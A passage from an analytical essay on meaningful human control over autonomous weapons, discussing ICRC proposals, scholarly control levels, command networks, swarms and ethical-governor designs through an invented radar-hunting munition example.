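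To apply the law, these people have to know the circumstances at the time of the attack. Under the rule of distinction, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to drive soldiers to the front is a military objective during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards. Proportionality requires attackers to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage, and both can change with time and place. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce the harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Because this duty continues during the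 attack, the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

But the user of an autonomous weapon knows the target profile, not the particular target, place or time. An order that covers many unknown attacks therefore seems to lack the information the duties require.

Roff and Moyes infer that people must exercise judgement on each attack. The ICRC draws the weaker conclusion that a commander can do the legal assessment beforehand, but only by making sure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if strict limits leave few possible outcomes.

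The weaker conclusion is easier to defend. If a stretch of sea contains enemy warships and nothing else, an officer can know that a strike on any of them would be lawful without knowing which one the weapon will hit. On land, where traffic, repair crews and field hospitals move around, knowing the general situation is a much poorer substitute for knowing the circumstances of a particular strike. The ICRC's position is fairly close to Roorda's, since both require foresight over the whole area and period. They differ mainly in that Roorda leaves it to the officer to narrow or cancel a doubtful mission, while the ICRC wants a treaty to set limits that no officer may exceed.

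The ICRC also argues that using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If another available weapon would let a person step in before the strike and so reduce the harm to civilians, the ICRC says, the law may require the commander to use it.

### What counts as one attack

All of this depends on how much a single "attack" can include. Suppose a commander in the invented radar example launches ten version A munitions into ten adjoining boxes, covering 4,000 square kilometres in total. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander can make a single judgement and claim to have controlled it, but if each strike is an attack, the commander must make up to ten judgements, each about a different place.

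The treaty doesn't settle what counts as a single attack, because its definition covers any violent act against the enemy, offensive or defensive, and sets no upper limit on size or duration. The ICRC proposes counting a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a person or object, and treating that attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. Counting each engagement separately prevents a commander from treating many engagements as one attack. Using activation as the starting point has an odd result, since an attack on a field hospital can begin fifty minutes before the hospital is there. But if the attack began only when the sensor found a match, the legal duties would apply when nobody was in a position to perform them. The ICRC cites as a precedent the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

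Bundling also has some legal support. Several states, including Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, hold that attackers may assess military advantage across an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for munitions that seek out radars as part of a complex assault on an air-defence system, provided the assault as a whole is a finite event with defined limits. The commander of the ten munitions could therefore judge the value of each radar by its role in the enemy's air defence, but would still have to consider the civilians around each one.

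Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has fixed how far apart the targets of one attack may be, or how long it may last. They fear that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a commander can approve a whole campaign as a single attack. They want the requirement of meaningful human control to prevent this.

That may be good policy, but it weakens the claim that existing law contains the requirement. One can't derive a duty of control from the word "attack" and then use that duty to define the word. Roff and Moyes seem to partly accept this, because they describe the choice of boundaries as political. They show what would go wrong if the meaning of "attack" kept expanding. This is a good reason for states to agree on a limit, but it doesn't show that they have already agreed on one.

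### The limits the Red Cross recommended

The Red Cross committee had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits, but left open whether these should be law or policy. In May 2021 it said they should be law. ICRC (2021) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and a second ban on using autonomous weapons against people. The second ban rests partly on ethics and partly on how quickly a person's legal status can change. Sensor data may look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it to fire.

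For all other autonomous weapons, the committee recommended a combination of limits:

- **Targets.** The weapon attacks only things that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, and not things that become military through their use, such as a hotel full of troops.
- **Duration, area and scale.** All three stay small enough for people to exercise judgement about a specific attack.
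- **Setting.** Forces use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision.** A person can supervise effectively, intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

The ICRC gives no figures for hours or square kilometres, so two governments could sign the same text and disagree about whether a given mission complies. The limit on setting is the most demanding, because it has to hold for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC's 2025 paper qualifies the last limit by asking for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The European proposal of 2022 also makes an exception, for what is technically not feasible, but doesn't specify what has to happen instead.

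Some proponents of autonomous weapons reply that machines may eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than people do. The ICRC answers that people use the weapon in either case, so the proper comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not specifically chosen. This seems right. The committee also says that autonomous weapons always make it harder to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack. It infers this from how the weapons work rather than from a record of results, and a gun that shoots down missiles over open water might well be an exception.

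### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose objection to control by planning alone came up earlier, also think it a mistake to look for one rule that fits every weapon. A rule loose enough for missile defence is too loose for a munition searching a town, and a rule strict enough for the town would forbid the missile defence. As Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), see it, human control has three jobs, whatever the weapon. It must catch failures before they harm civilians, it must keep someone criminally responsible, and it must ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. How much control these jobs require varies, and the two scholars distinguish five levels, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

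1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks according to goals that people fixed at planning or launch, with no further human involvement.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions as "if-then" rules, where the "if" part describes the mission, its location and how the weapon works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects such as incoming shells in a sufficiently structured setting, then level 4 is enough. Level 3 might be enough for targets that people have already chosen in deliberate planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for weapons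 aimed at people in places without civilians, because someone can still check whether the enemy is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, swarming and learned behaviour each bring the requirement back towards levels 1 and 2.

Requiring human control of each attack rules out level 5, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the operator effectively chooses the target. A salvo of missiles that divide a particular line of tanks among themselves still counts as level 1 because a person picked that line of tanks, but a missile that searches for any valid target within a set area does not.

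Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal differs from the ICRC's mainly in how it treats weapons that nobody anticipated. The ICRC would permit such a weapon, within limits, if it fell outside the two bans, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 human control until states agreed otherwise. This closes a loophole, but one government could then block an exception that all the others consider harmless.

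### The two radar hunters

Version A, which receives nothing after launch, does better under the original slogan than one might expect. It has one warhead, so it can make only one attack, and the officer takes a positive action to start that attack by launching it. Its weakness is that the officer knows the profile and the edges of the box, but nothing about the particular radar that will set the munition off or what will be next to it. Roff and Moyes want a person to act while the information is still relevant, and in this box much of it is out of date within half an hour.

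Version A meets the ICRC's standard for targets, since a military radar is military by nature. It fails the standard for setting once the field hospital arrives, and nobody can supervise it. It could meet the fallback requirement by destroying itself when its time ran out, but that would not have saved the hospital at minute fifty. If the force had version B in stock with a working link, the duty of precaution might have required the commander to choose B.

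Version B accepts updates and an abort order, so it comes closer than version A. The ICRC would ask whether the supervisor can see enough to know when to abort, and in the example B sends nothing back. Amoroso and Tamburrini would put version A at level 5 and version B at level 4 at best, a level they reserve for defensive weapons. B is a loitering attack weapon, so on their scale it ought to be at level 1 or 2. To comply, it would have to send its candidate targets to a person and wait for the person to choose. That would probably have saved the hospital, but the force would be unable to use the weapon when the enemy jammed the link, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon.

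### Weapons already in service

The most common objection is that a strict rule would outlaw weapons that armed forces have used for decades with little controversy. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) counted at least 30 countries with automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft. People decide when to switch on these defences and then supervise them, but they do not fire at each target themselves, because there may not be time.

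Horowitz and Scharre aimed their sharpest criticism at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who campaign on the subject. In 2014 it demanded that commanders have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre observe that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Almost no weapon in history has met the committee's standard, so it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomous ones. They prefer a looser test, in which people make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that their action is lawful, and have effective control through good design, testing and training.

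The point about the rock is weaker than it sounds. A rock lands a second or two after someone throws it, usually where the thrower is looking, so the thrower's information has no time to become outdated. During a munition's two-hour search, the information behind the attack can become outdated, so it seems reasonable that the need for an abort order should grow with the time between the decision and the effect.

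Most versions of the view would still allow missile defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini make an exception for them, and Roff and Moyes leave room for very fast intervention by another system. The ICRC says in *Autonomous weapons* that it understands its proposals to be in line with current military practice. It adds in its 2021 background paper that most of the weapons now in service run in autonomous mode only for short periods. The objection therefore counts only against the strictest versions of the rule.

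Radar-hunting munitions are harder to accommodate. Israel's Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours searching for radar signals, and needs no human action after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that in that time an enemy may move a radar from an empty field to a site near a school. Their rule would forbid using the Harpy NG this way unless states agreed on an exception, and the ICRC's rule would confine it to places without civilians. Defenders of such rules have to argue that a familiar weapon can still be unacceptable. They have a precedent in anti-personnel mines, which armies used for decades before most states banned them in 1997.

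Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite the British Brimstone missile, whose original version chose its own targets within a set area. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target by laser. The case shows that a force can find this kind of autonomy unacceptable in its own operations. The Royal Air Force may not have thought it unlawful, though, since rules of engagement are often stricter than the law.

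### A firefight in Khowst

Some people who have had to make these judgements on the spot also support the case for them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) recalls leading US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

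The story is an unusual argument for human judgement, because the human in it got it wrong. Ramos concedes that a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but thinks letting a machine make the decision would be a mistake. In close ground combat, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, roughly where Amoroso and Tamburrini would also relax their rule.

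The firefight is good evidence that a person at the scene, with trained observers and a working radio, can still attack the wrong people. It also illustrates what Article 36 means by accountability, because someone could truthfully call the attack "my decision". But it doesn't show whether a machine would have done better or worse, since no machine faced the same choice, and one incident can't establish how often either would err. It also doesn't support Ramos's larger forecast that more data and computing power will not close the gap in judgement.

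All the reports agreed, which is the detail most relevant to a command network. Ramos had the authority to hold fire, but no report gave a reason to do so. An officer supervising version B from a headquarters could easily be in the same position.

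## The case that the network itself weakens human control

Most of the reports that misled Ramos in Khowst came from soldiers whom Ramos could question. Officers in headquarters increasingly work from reports that software has produced or edited, and they may have nobody to question about them. Some lawyers and social scientists think this is the real threat to human control. They agree with the officers and military lawyers who say that a lone killer robot is the wrong way to picture an autonomous weapon. But they worry about how the network affects the people around the weapon, whose presence those officers find reassuring.

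Van Rompaey (2019) argues in *Shifting From Autonomous Weapons to Military Networks* that people picture an autonomous weapon as a replacement soldier, so they expect it to have one body and one mind. They therefore overlook technologies that have neither, including some that influence what human soldiers decide. Van Rompaey proposes that lawyers study people and machines together and ask how the technology influences human decisions in war. Under this approach, a program that ranks possible targets would presumably deserve as much attention as a munition that selects its own.

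Hin-Yan Liu had earlier raised a similar doubt in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, questioning whether lawyers should treat such systems as "weapons" at all. In *From the autonomy framework towards networks and systems approach* (2019), Liu argues that the usual focus on autonomy raises the easiest legal problems, such as who is liable. Looking at networks and systems reveals "legal mysteries", for which lawyers have no ready answer, and Liu takes this as support for a moratorium on deploying autonomous weapons. Van Rompaey is more optimistic and thinks the network view will make it easier to adapt the law. Both might be right about the network view, since describing a problem more accurately can make it look harder.

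### From a network for commanders to a network that fights

Armed forces wanted these networks long before anyone worried that they might weaken human control. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's collection *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the media scholar Christoph Ernst traces how the idea changed. In the 1990s American strategists took ideas about networked computers from business and the early internet and called the result "network-centric warfare". In a 2003 overview, the Pentagon promised that connecting sensors, decision makers and shooters would give everyone a shared awareness of the battle and speed up command. Units would also "self-synchronise". For example, when the network registered that a unit was running low on fuel, supplies would set out before anyone asked for them. The aim was to help people make better decisions sooner.

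By about 2020, Ernst finds, arms companies were instead describing a "combat cloud" for the Future Combat Air System, a fighter programme of Germany, France and Spain. It was to connect crewed aircraft with drones and other forces, and to use AI to turn sensor data into information for action. One text, by a consortium of four German companies, closely matches the radar example. The companies write that to defeat an enemy's air-defence network, their own network must coordinate reconnaissance, target recognition, tracking and attack "in a highly automated way". They add that humans must be integrated into the decisions, but Ernst thinks they do so almost by reflex.

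Ernst concludes that autonomy has become a "network effect", arising from the connections and not only from the drone. The pilot of a crewed jet also receives targets and recommendations from the cloud, so having a person in the cockpit doesn't determine how much that person decides. However, Ernst's evidence is mostly publicity, so it shows what companies hope to sell rather than what any air force can do.

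Critics describe at least five ways such a network would weaken control, but they tend not to distinguish between them. Separating them is useful because evidence for one may not support another.

### A picture that software has already interpreted

A supervisor rarely sees what a sensor detects. In the radar strike, one program might discard the weak pulses, and a second might compare the rest with the library of known transmitters and give the best match a score of, say, 70 per cent. A third merges that match with a shape in the drone's video, and a red symbol appears on the map. The supervisor sees the symbol, but probably not the score or the pulses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the resulting way of war as a product of both physical observation and digital construction.

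The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), gives an example of how such a construction can go wrong. A neural network appeared to tell wolves from dogs but was reacting to the background, because the wolves in its training pictures tended to stand on snow. The researchers caused this error on purpose, but it can also happen by accident. A correct answer reached for a bad reason looks the same on a display as any other correct answer.

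This creates a supervision problem for version B, the munition that receives updates. Suppose the network mistakes electrical noise from a repair workshop for the radar and sends B the workshop's position. B turns towards it. The supervisor checks B's course against the map and finds that they agree. They must agree because both depend on the same mistaken position, so the check confirms only that B is following the network. If B's own sensor relies on the same signal library, it will probably repeat the mistake.

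Commanders have always worked from processed information. A general in 1944 looked at a map that clerks had marked up from radio messages, many of them wrong. The critics therefore need a narrower claim, that software makes uncertainty harder to see than clerks did and gives everybody the same mistake at once. Designers could show supervisors the confidence score and the raw signal, or give them a sensor whose data takes a separate route, but this would help only if the supervisors had time to look.

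### Choosing from a list

Schwarz calls the killer robot a data infrastructure paired with a weapons platform, and argues that much of the moral difficulty lies in the mundane sorting that software does before anyone approves a strike. The US Army's ATLAS project, for instance, aimed to give a vehicle's crew a list of "objects of interest", so that software would do much of the searching before the crew fired.

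In a hypothetical example, a headquarters receives 1,000 sensor signals in an afternoon. Software marks twelve as possible enemy radars and ranks them, the staff examine the top three, and an officer approves one. The officer has a real choice among the three and can reject them all. But the officer does not know whether one of the other 997 signals was more important, and because the staff have time to check so few, the ranking largely determines what gets attacked.

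Ekelhof found that human analysts also narrow everyone else's options, so the critics have to explain why it is worse when software does it. Schwarz answers that an operator who works under a commander learns the commander's background, preferences and biases, and so may recognise an order that reflects a prejudice, but usually can't recognise a prejudice that comes from the data behind a program.

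This argument seems partly right. But many people in a multinational headquarters don't know each other either, and engineers can check a program for bias by running it on ten thousand old cases, far more than an analyst would agree to work through. Software may therefore be easier to examine than an analyst before a war, though harder to question during it.

Version B adds a less obvious kind of upstream choice. Suppose the box contains two enemy radars, one in open country and one beside a village. Software suggests moving the estimated position six kilometres east, and an analyst accepts. B flies east, finds the radar beside the village and attacks it. The launching officer approved a type of target, and the analyst corrected a coordinate. Neither would say they had chosen to attack beside the village, although the correction led to that attack.

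### Less time to think

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, writing in Bächle and Bareis's collection, describes a vicious circle. Armed forces automate because they expect fighting to become faster and because they depend on complex networks that an enemy can disrupt. More automation then makes the fighting faster and the networks more complex, which seems to justify automating still more. Suchman thinks lawful judgement needs time to assess a situation, and this cycle keeps reducing that time.

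Schwarz also draws on Noel Sharkey's use of psychology. People reason deliberately about unfamiliar or weighty matters and automatically about routine ones. Automatic reasoning is quick because it fits fragments into a familiar story and ignores doubts and missing evidence. Hurried people rely on it more, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they also tend to trust the computer. Training might help, but Schwarz doubts it would be enough. To step in quickly, an operator must recognise the situation on the screen from memory, and frequent software updates can make those memories unreliable.

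Suppose version B has a return link, reports each match to the supervisor, and strikes forty seconds after the match. The report and an abort order each take five seconds to arrive, which leaves the supervisor thirty seconds to respond. A supervisor with one munition may be able to check the drone's video in that time. If the same supervisor is watching six munitions and two report at once, there are about fifteen seconds for each. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Schwarz quotes, warned in 1960 that with a fast enough machine "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off".

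Automation can also give people time, however. If software locates a radar in two minutes instead of twenty, the staff gain eighteen minutes, which they could spend looking for civilians or attacking something else. The argument depends on which they choose. The critics expect them to attack something else, because the enemy is speeding up too. The Army wanted ATLAS to acquire, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than a crew working manually. That aim gives the critics some support, but it doesn't show how staffs have actually spent the time they saved.

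### Many small decisions

The political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025) uses the term "distributed agency" in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a brief for a Canadian think tank. Agency is the ability to make choices and act. Bode argues that when people work with AI, choices arise from the interaction, so studying the person and the machine separately can't explain them. In a military network, several people may use several systems that also feed data to each other, which leaves each person less room to decide.

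The danger is easier to see with numbers, which are again invented. Version B starts with a 1 per cent chance of hitting something it shouldn't. An engineer loosens the matching rule so that B can recognise radars that transmit only briefly. An analyst makes the search box slightly larger. A staff officer shrinks the safety margin around protected sites because the old margin blocked too many attacks, and a planner adds half an hour to the search. Each change multiplies the risk by 1.5, and the person who made it can defend it. Together the changes raise the risk to about 5 per cent (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06), and nobody has asked the launching officer whether that is acceptable.

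An army would answer that it is the commander's job to add up these changes. A commander can do that if somebody reports all four, and software could even do the adding. The failure is organisational and could happen without any AI. It also doesn't require machines to have agency in any deep sense, so one can take the worry seriously while rejecting Bode's more philosophical claim about where agency lies.

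Bode also borrows the idea of a "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a person near the end of an automated process may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. In the radar example, that person is the supervisor with the abort button. This weakens the view that a chain of command secures responsibility, because investigators could trace the strike to a named officer who is the wrong person to blame.

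Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) reviews a book by Anthony King, who drew on interviews with 123 insiders from the American, British and Israeli military and technology worlds. King concludes that AI is not replacing people, and that it is also wrong to describe machines as their equal partners. This is some evidence against the more dramatic claim that people have stopped deciding, but weaker evidence against the mechanisms described in this section, because someone who picks one target from a list of three could sincerely tell an interviewer that they were in charge.

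### Swarms

Human control can also weaken when weapons react to each other. The sociologist Jens Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, reserves the word "swarm" for robots that organise themselves without central control. Each robot follows fairly simple rules and responds to its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from these responses. In a 2016 test, the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones. A few appeared to crash, and the Pentagon said the group could rearrange itself to keep covering the area. Commanders give orders to such a swarm as a whole, not to individual drones.

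Small changes can have large effects on a swarm. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2016 that it would be hard to know beforehand whether a group's adaptations would help or harm a mission. Problems can arise when the robots interact, when the environment isn't what the designers expected, or when a person intervenes. Hälterlein therefore argues that neither rules set in advance nor a supervisor on the loop can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks.

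In a hypothetical swarm, ten version B munitions share what they detect and treat a radar as confirmed once three of them report it. One munition mistakes a hospital's generator for a radar. Two neighbours pass the report on, so the swarm counts a single detection as three reports. Each munition has followed its rule, and tests of a single munition would not have revealed the fault. The supervisor notices and aborts the munition nearest the hospital, but the swarm has a rule for filling gaps and sends another in its place.

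A competent engineer could prevent both errors by labelling each report with its origin and making the abort order cover a place instead of a single munition. Interactions that nobody has thought of are harder to prevent. Suchman, drawing on the computer scientist David Parnas's criticism of American missile defence in the 1980s, points out that tests can show that software follows its specification, but not that the specification fits the conditions of a real battle.

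Supporters of swarms propose to control them indirectly, by adjusting the rules the robots follow and giving orders for the mission as a whole. A Pentagon project called OFFSET planned a playbook of tactics that a small infantry unit could use to direct up to 250 robots. John Schmitt, a US Marine officer who led a revision of the Marine Corps' command manual, said a force should be "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'" because it adapts best there. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, who popularised military swarming in 2000, were more cautious and wanted someone to keep "topsight", an overview of the whole operation.

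Hälterlein's conclusion is hard to dispute but fairly weak, because no method of control eliminates the risk of error for any weapon. How much risk the interactions add matters more, but there is little public evidence about that from combat. Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 to search for targets and relay information, but the description of its "collective behaviours" comes from the manufacturer.

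### Would every modern army be an autonomous weapon?

If taking targets from a combat cloud makes a crewed jet partly autonomous, then nearly every modern air force is partly autonomous too, and perhaps an artillery battery with a fire-control computer already was in 1980. A term this broad would not help diplomats decide what to ban.

Some of the critics invite this objection. Schwarz wants to include systems that keep a person in the targeting loop. Suchman moves from the weapon to military institutions and then to the need for public control over the decision to go to war. That may well be the most important decision in any war, but it is only distantly related to whether version B hits a hospital.

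*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys military systems ranging from logistics software to swarms, and argues that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. It cites a 2020 work by Schwarz as an example of using "AI" imprecisely. The mechanisms in this section partly support the paper's argument, since emergent behaviour is a problem for a swarm but not for a single program that ranks targets.

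The critics' best reply is that they don't need to call the army a weapon. Suchman argues that particular arrangements of people and technology make autonomy possible, so one should ask how much room each arrangement leaves for human responsibility. Bode places arrangements on a spectrum, from those that favour human choices to those that favour the machine's, and suggests that armed forces map their practices along it and set thresholds of risk. Machine influence may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. A jet with a navigation computer and a munition that searches for radars would both be on the spectrum, but far apart.

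This mostly answers the objection, but it makes regulation harder, because a ban needs a clear threshold and a spectrum doesn't provide one. Bode leaves the thresholds to political leaders and armed forces, who may prefer permissive ones. Liu's moratorium would stop deployment while lawyers work on the unresolved questions, but someone would still have to define which systems it covers, and that would bring back the category the critics hoped to move beyond.

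### What the critics should expect to find

A spectrum is only useful if one can tell where an arrangement belongs on it, so the mechanisms need to have observable consequences. The critics mostly don't spell these out, but the following predictions seem fair to them:

| Mechanism | What one should find if it is real | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Processed picture | Supervisors miss errors in the shared picture more often than faults in the weapon's own behaviour, and do better with an independent sensor | They catch both kinds equally well, with or without the extra sensor |
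| Upstream choice | A change in the software's ranking changes what the force attacks, even when the same people give approval | Officers often reject the top suggestions or add targets of their own |
| Speed | As software saves time, staff spend less time on each target and attack more of them | Staff use the saved time for checking |
| Many small decisions | After a wrongful strike, investigators find that each step followed procedure and that nobody had both the full picture and the power to stop it | They usually find one person who had both |
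| Swarm interaction | Groups make errors that single weapons never made in tests, and larger groups make new ones | Tests of single weapons and small groups predict what large groups do |

The first four can also occur in a headquarters that uses no AI. Human analysts pass on inaccurate information, rush, and lose track of who decided what, so a single case of an officer approving a bad target under pressure is weak evidence about the network's effect. A better test would compare staffs with and without the software on similar targets and deadlines.

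## What a weapon must be told: rules of engagement, commander's intent and machine-readable orders

Somebody has to write the order that the weapon carries out, whether or not a command network weakens human control. Officers who give orders to people leave a lot out, because a pilot who meets something unexpected can use common sense or call back and ask. With a machine, the staff must load the missing parts beforehand, send them in flight, or accept that the weapon will act without them. Telling a weapon what it may attack is fairly easy, but it is much harder to express the purpose of the attack in a form that affects what the weapon does.

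### What goes into the order

The staff have to settle at least eight things before they release the radar-hunting munition. The details are invented, as in the earlier example.

| What the weapon needs | For the radar hunter | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | The radar's frequency and pulse pattern | After months, or as soon as the enemy changes the signal |
| Area and time limits | The 20 km by 20 km box, two hours | The limits stay valid, but what the staff know about the box is stale within half an hour |
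| Friendly positions | Coordinates of own and allied units | Within minutes, since a vehicle at 40 km/h covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes |
| No-strike list | Hospitals, schools and other protected places, each with a safety margin | Slowly for most entries, but a new field hospital can open at any time |
| Rules of engagement | Radars of this type only, nothing near the neutral border, an authorised level of collateral damage | After days or weeks, or at once if a ceasefire begins |
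| Purpose | Keep the corridor safe for our aircraft until dusk | As soon as somebody cancels or reroutes the flights |
| Abort conditions | Time up, low fuel, protected object nearby, abort order received | When the facts they refer to go out of date |
| Who may change the order | The launching officer, then the next duty officer | At the change of shift, or when the enemy hits the headquarters |

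How fast an item goes out of date matters less than whether the weapon could detect the change. A munition with a camera might detect that a truck has moved. But no sensor can detect that the air commander has cancelled the flights or that a new duty officer has taken over, because these are decisions that leave no trace outside headquarters. Version A of the munition receives nothing after launch, so it will never have this information, and version B will have it only if somebody sends it.

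Having the information isn't always enough either. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Even forces that reviewed every strike for law and policy harmed significant numbers of civilians. The vast majority of cases came from human error, in which people missed signs of civilians or mistook civilians for fighters. US forces struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the Saudi-led coalition struck several hospitals in Yemen, although the hospitals had reported their positions and were on the no-strike list. Haste seems to be part of the explanation, since most of the attacks on hospitals in Yemen came from dynamic targeting and the American strike was made at short notice to defend troops on the ground.

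One argument for loading the list into the weapon is that a computer can compare a coordinate with ten thousand entries in a fraction of a second, and it won't skip the check because troops are under fire.

The check is useless if the hospital opened an hour ago in a tent and nobody has listed it. The weapon would then have to recognise the hospital by itself, but the red cross and red crescent are signs for human eyes. Even a pilot may not be able to make out a coloured marking through an infrared sensor, as Devitt and colleagues point out. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes an emblem that several kinds of sensor could detect. A weapon that detected it would destroy itself or ask a person to call off the attack. The proposal also covers encryption and authentication, because an army could otherwise protect its radars by broadcasting that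 they were hospitals.

### Fixed rules

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin took the most ambitious approach to putting rules into a weapon, with a program that judges each attack before it happens. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call Arkin's "ethical governor" the most advanced prototype of its kind. It works in three steps:

1. The robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action.
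2. A second program compares the proposal with constraints that engineers have written in formal logic, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. The governor lets the action through only if the constraints permit it.

Some constraints are easy to encode. To apply "Do not attack anything within 500 metres of an entry on the no-strike list", a program only has to calculate the distance between two coordinates. Proportionality is much harder, because the program needs an estimate of the number of civilians nearby, a value for the radar, and a way to weigh one against the other, which the law doesn't provide.

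David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, would have commanders supply it. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, Omand proposes that they assign explicit weights to military effect, civilian harm, confidence in the intelligence and so on, and that the machine act on those weights and log them. In its simplest form, the rule might be to attack if

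*p* × *v* > *w* × *h*

where *p* is the probability that the target is what it seems to be, *v* is its military value, *h* is the number of civilian casualties to expect, and *w* is the commander's weight for each casualty. The formula and the following numbers are illustrations, not Omand's. If *p* is 0.9, *v* is 10, *w* is 5 and *h* is 0.5, the left side is 9 and the right side is 2.5, so the weapon attacks. It would keep attacking until *h* reached 1.8.

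Omand sees this explicitness as a strength because a commander who sets the weights can answer for them, whereas it is very hard to reconstruct a decision that a soldier made in three seconds under fire. That seems right, but a commander who enters a 5 has also decided, perhaps without realising it, that this radar is worth up to 1.8 civilian casualties. A log can record who chose the number, but not whether they understood the effect it would have in a thousand different places.

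In 2014 a commission chaired by Omand concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions in ground operations. Omand has since changed his mind because of progress in AI, though the essay cites no test in which a machine made the judgments those conventions require well.

Galliott and Scholz want to avoid the weighing altogether. They argue that the more a machine has to interpret, the more chances it has to make a fatal error, especially when interests conflict. Their "minimally just" weapon gets its target from people and the normal targeting process, and has only a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit, such as protected symbols and sites and people who are surrendering. If it unexpectedly detects one of these in the target area, it does not carry out the order, switches to a fail-safe action and logs what happened. For example, a guided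 bomb heading for a Red Cross building would recognise the emblem and abort.

The design depends heavily on the word "unexpectedly". If the staff already know about a red cross near the target and have approved the strike, the weapon goes ahead. This partly deals with cheating, since the staff can ask the Red Cross whether an emblem on an ammunition depot is genuine. It also means that the weapon can stop a strike if the staff overlooked an emblem, but not if they knew about it and wrongly approved the strike.

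Critics could also object that machines are easy to fool. In one experiment, researchers put marks that looked like wear and tear on a stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign every time. Galliott and Scholz reply that another team repeated the test using a system that must first find the sign in a scene, and that system made no errors. They admit that more research is needed. A road sign is also easier to recognize than a tent in smoke.

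*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, a later chapter by the same two scholars, expands the idea into fourteen guidelines. They leave decisions to sacrifice specific lives to military commanders and have machines minimise innocent casualties. Others cover the weapon's security, machines that keep learning, fail-safes, training, and recording each transfer of responsibility. The chapter lists complacency as a possible consequence. An officer who believes the munition will reject a bad target may check the target less carefully.

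The minimal design only partly suits the radar-hunting munition. It requires a person to have picked the target, but a force sends out a searching munition because nobody has been able to find one. The list of forbidden objects could still prevent some attacks, provided the munition has a sensor that can detect those objects. A seeker that only picks up radar pulses cannot detect a red cross emblem.

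### Orders with branches

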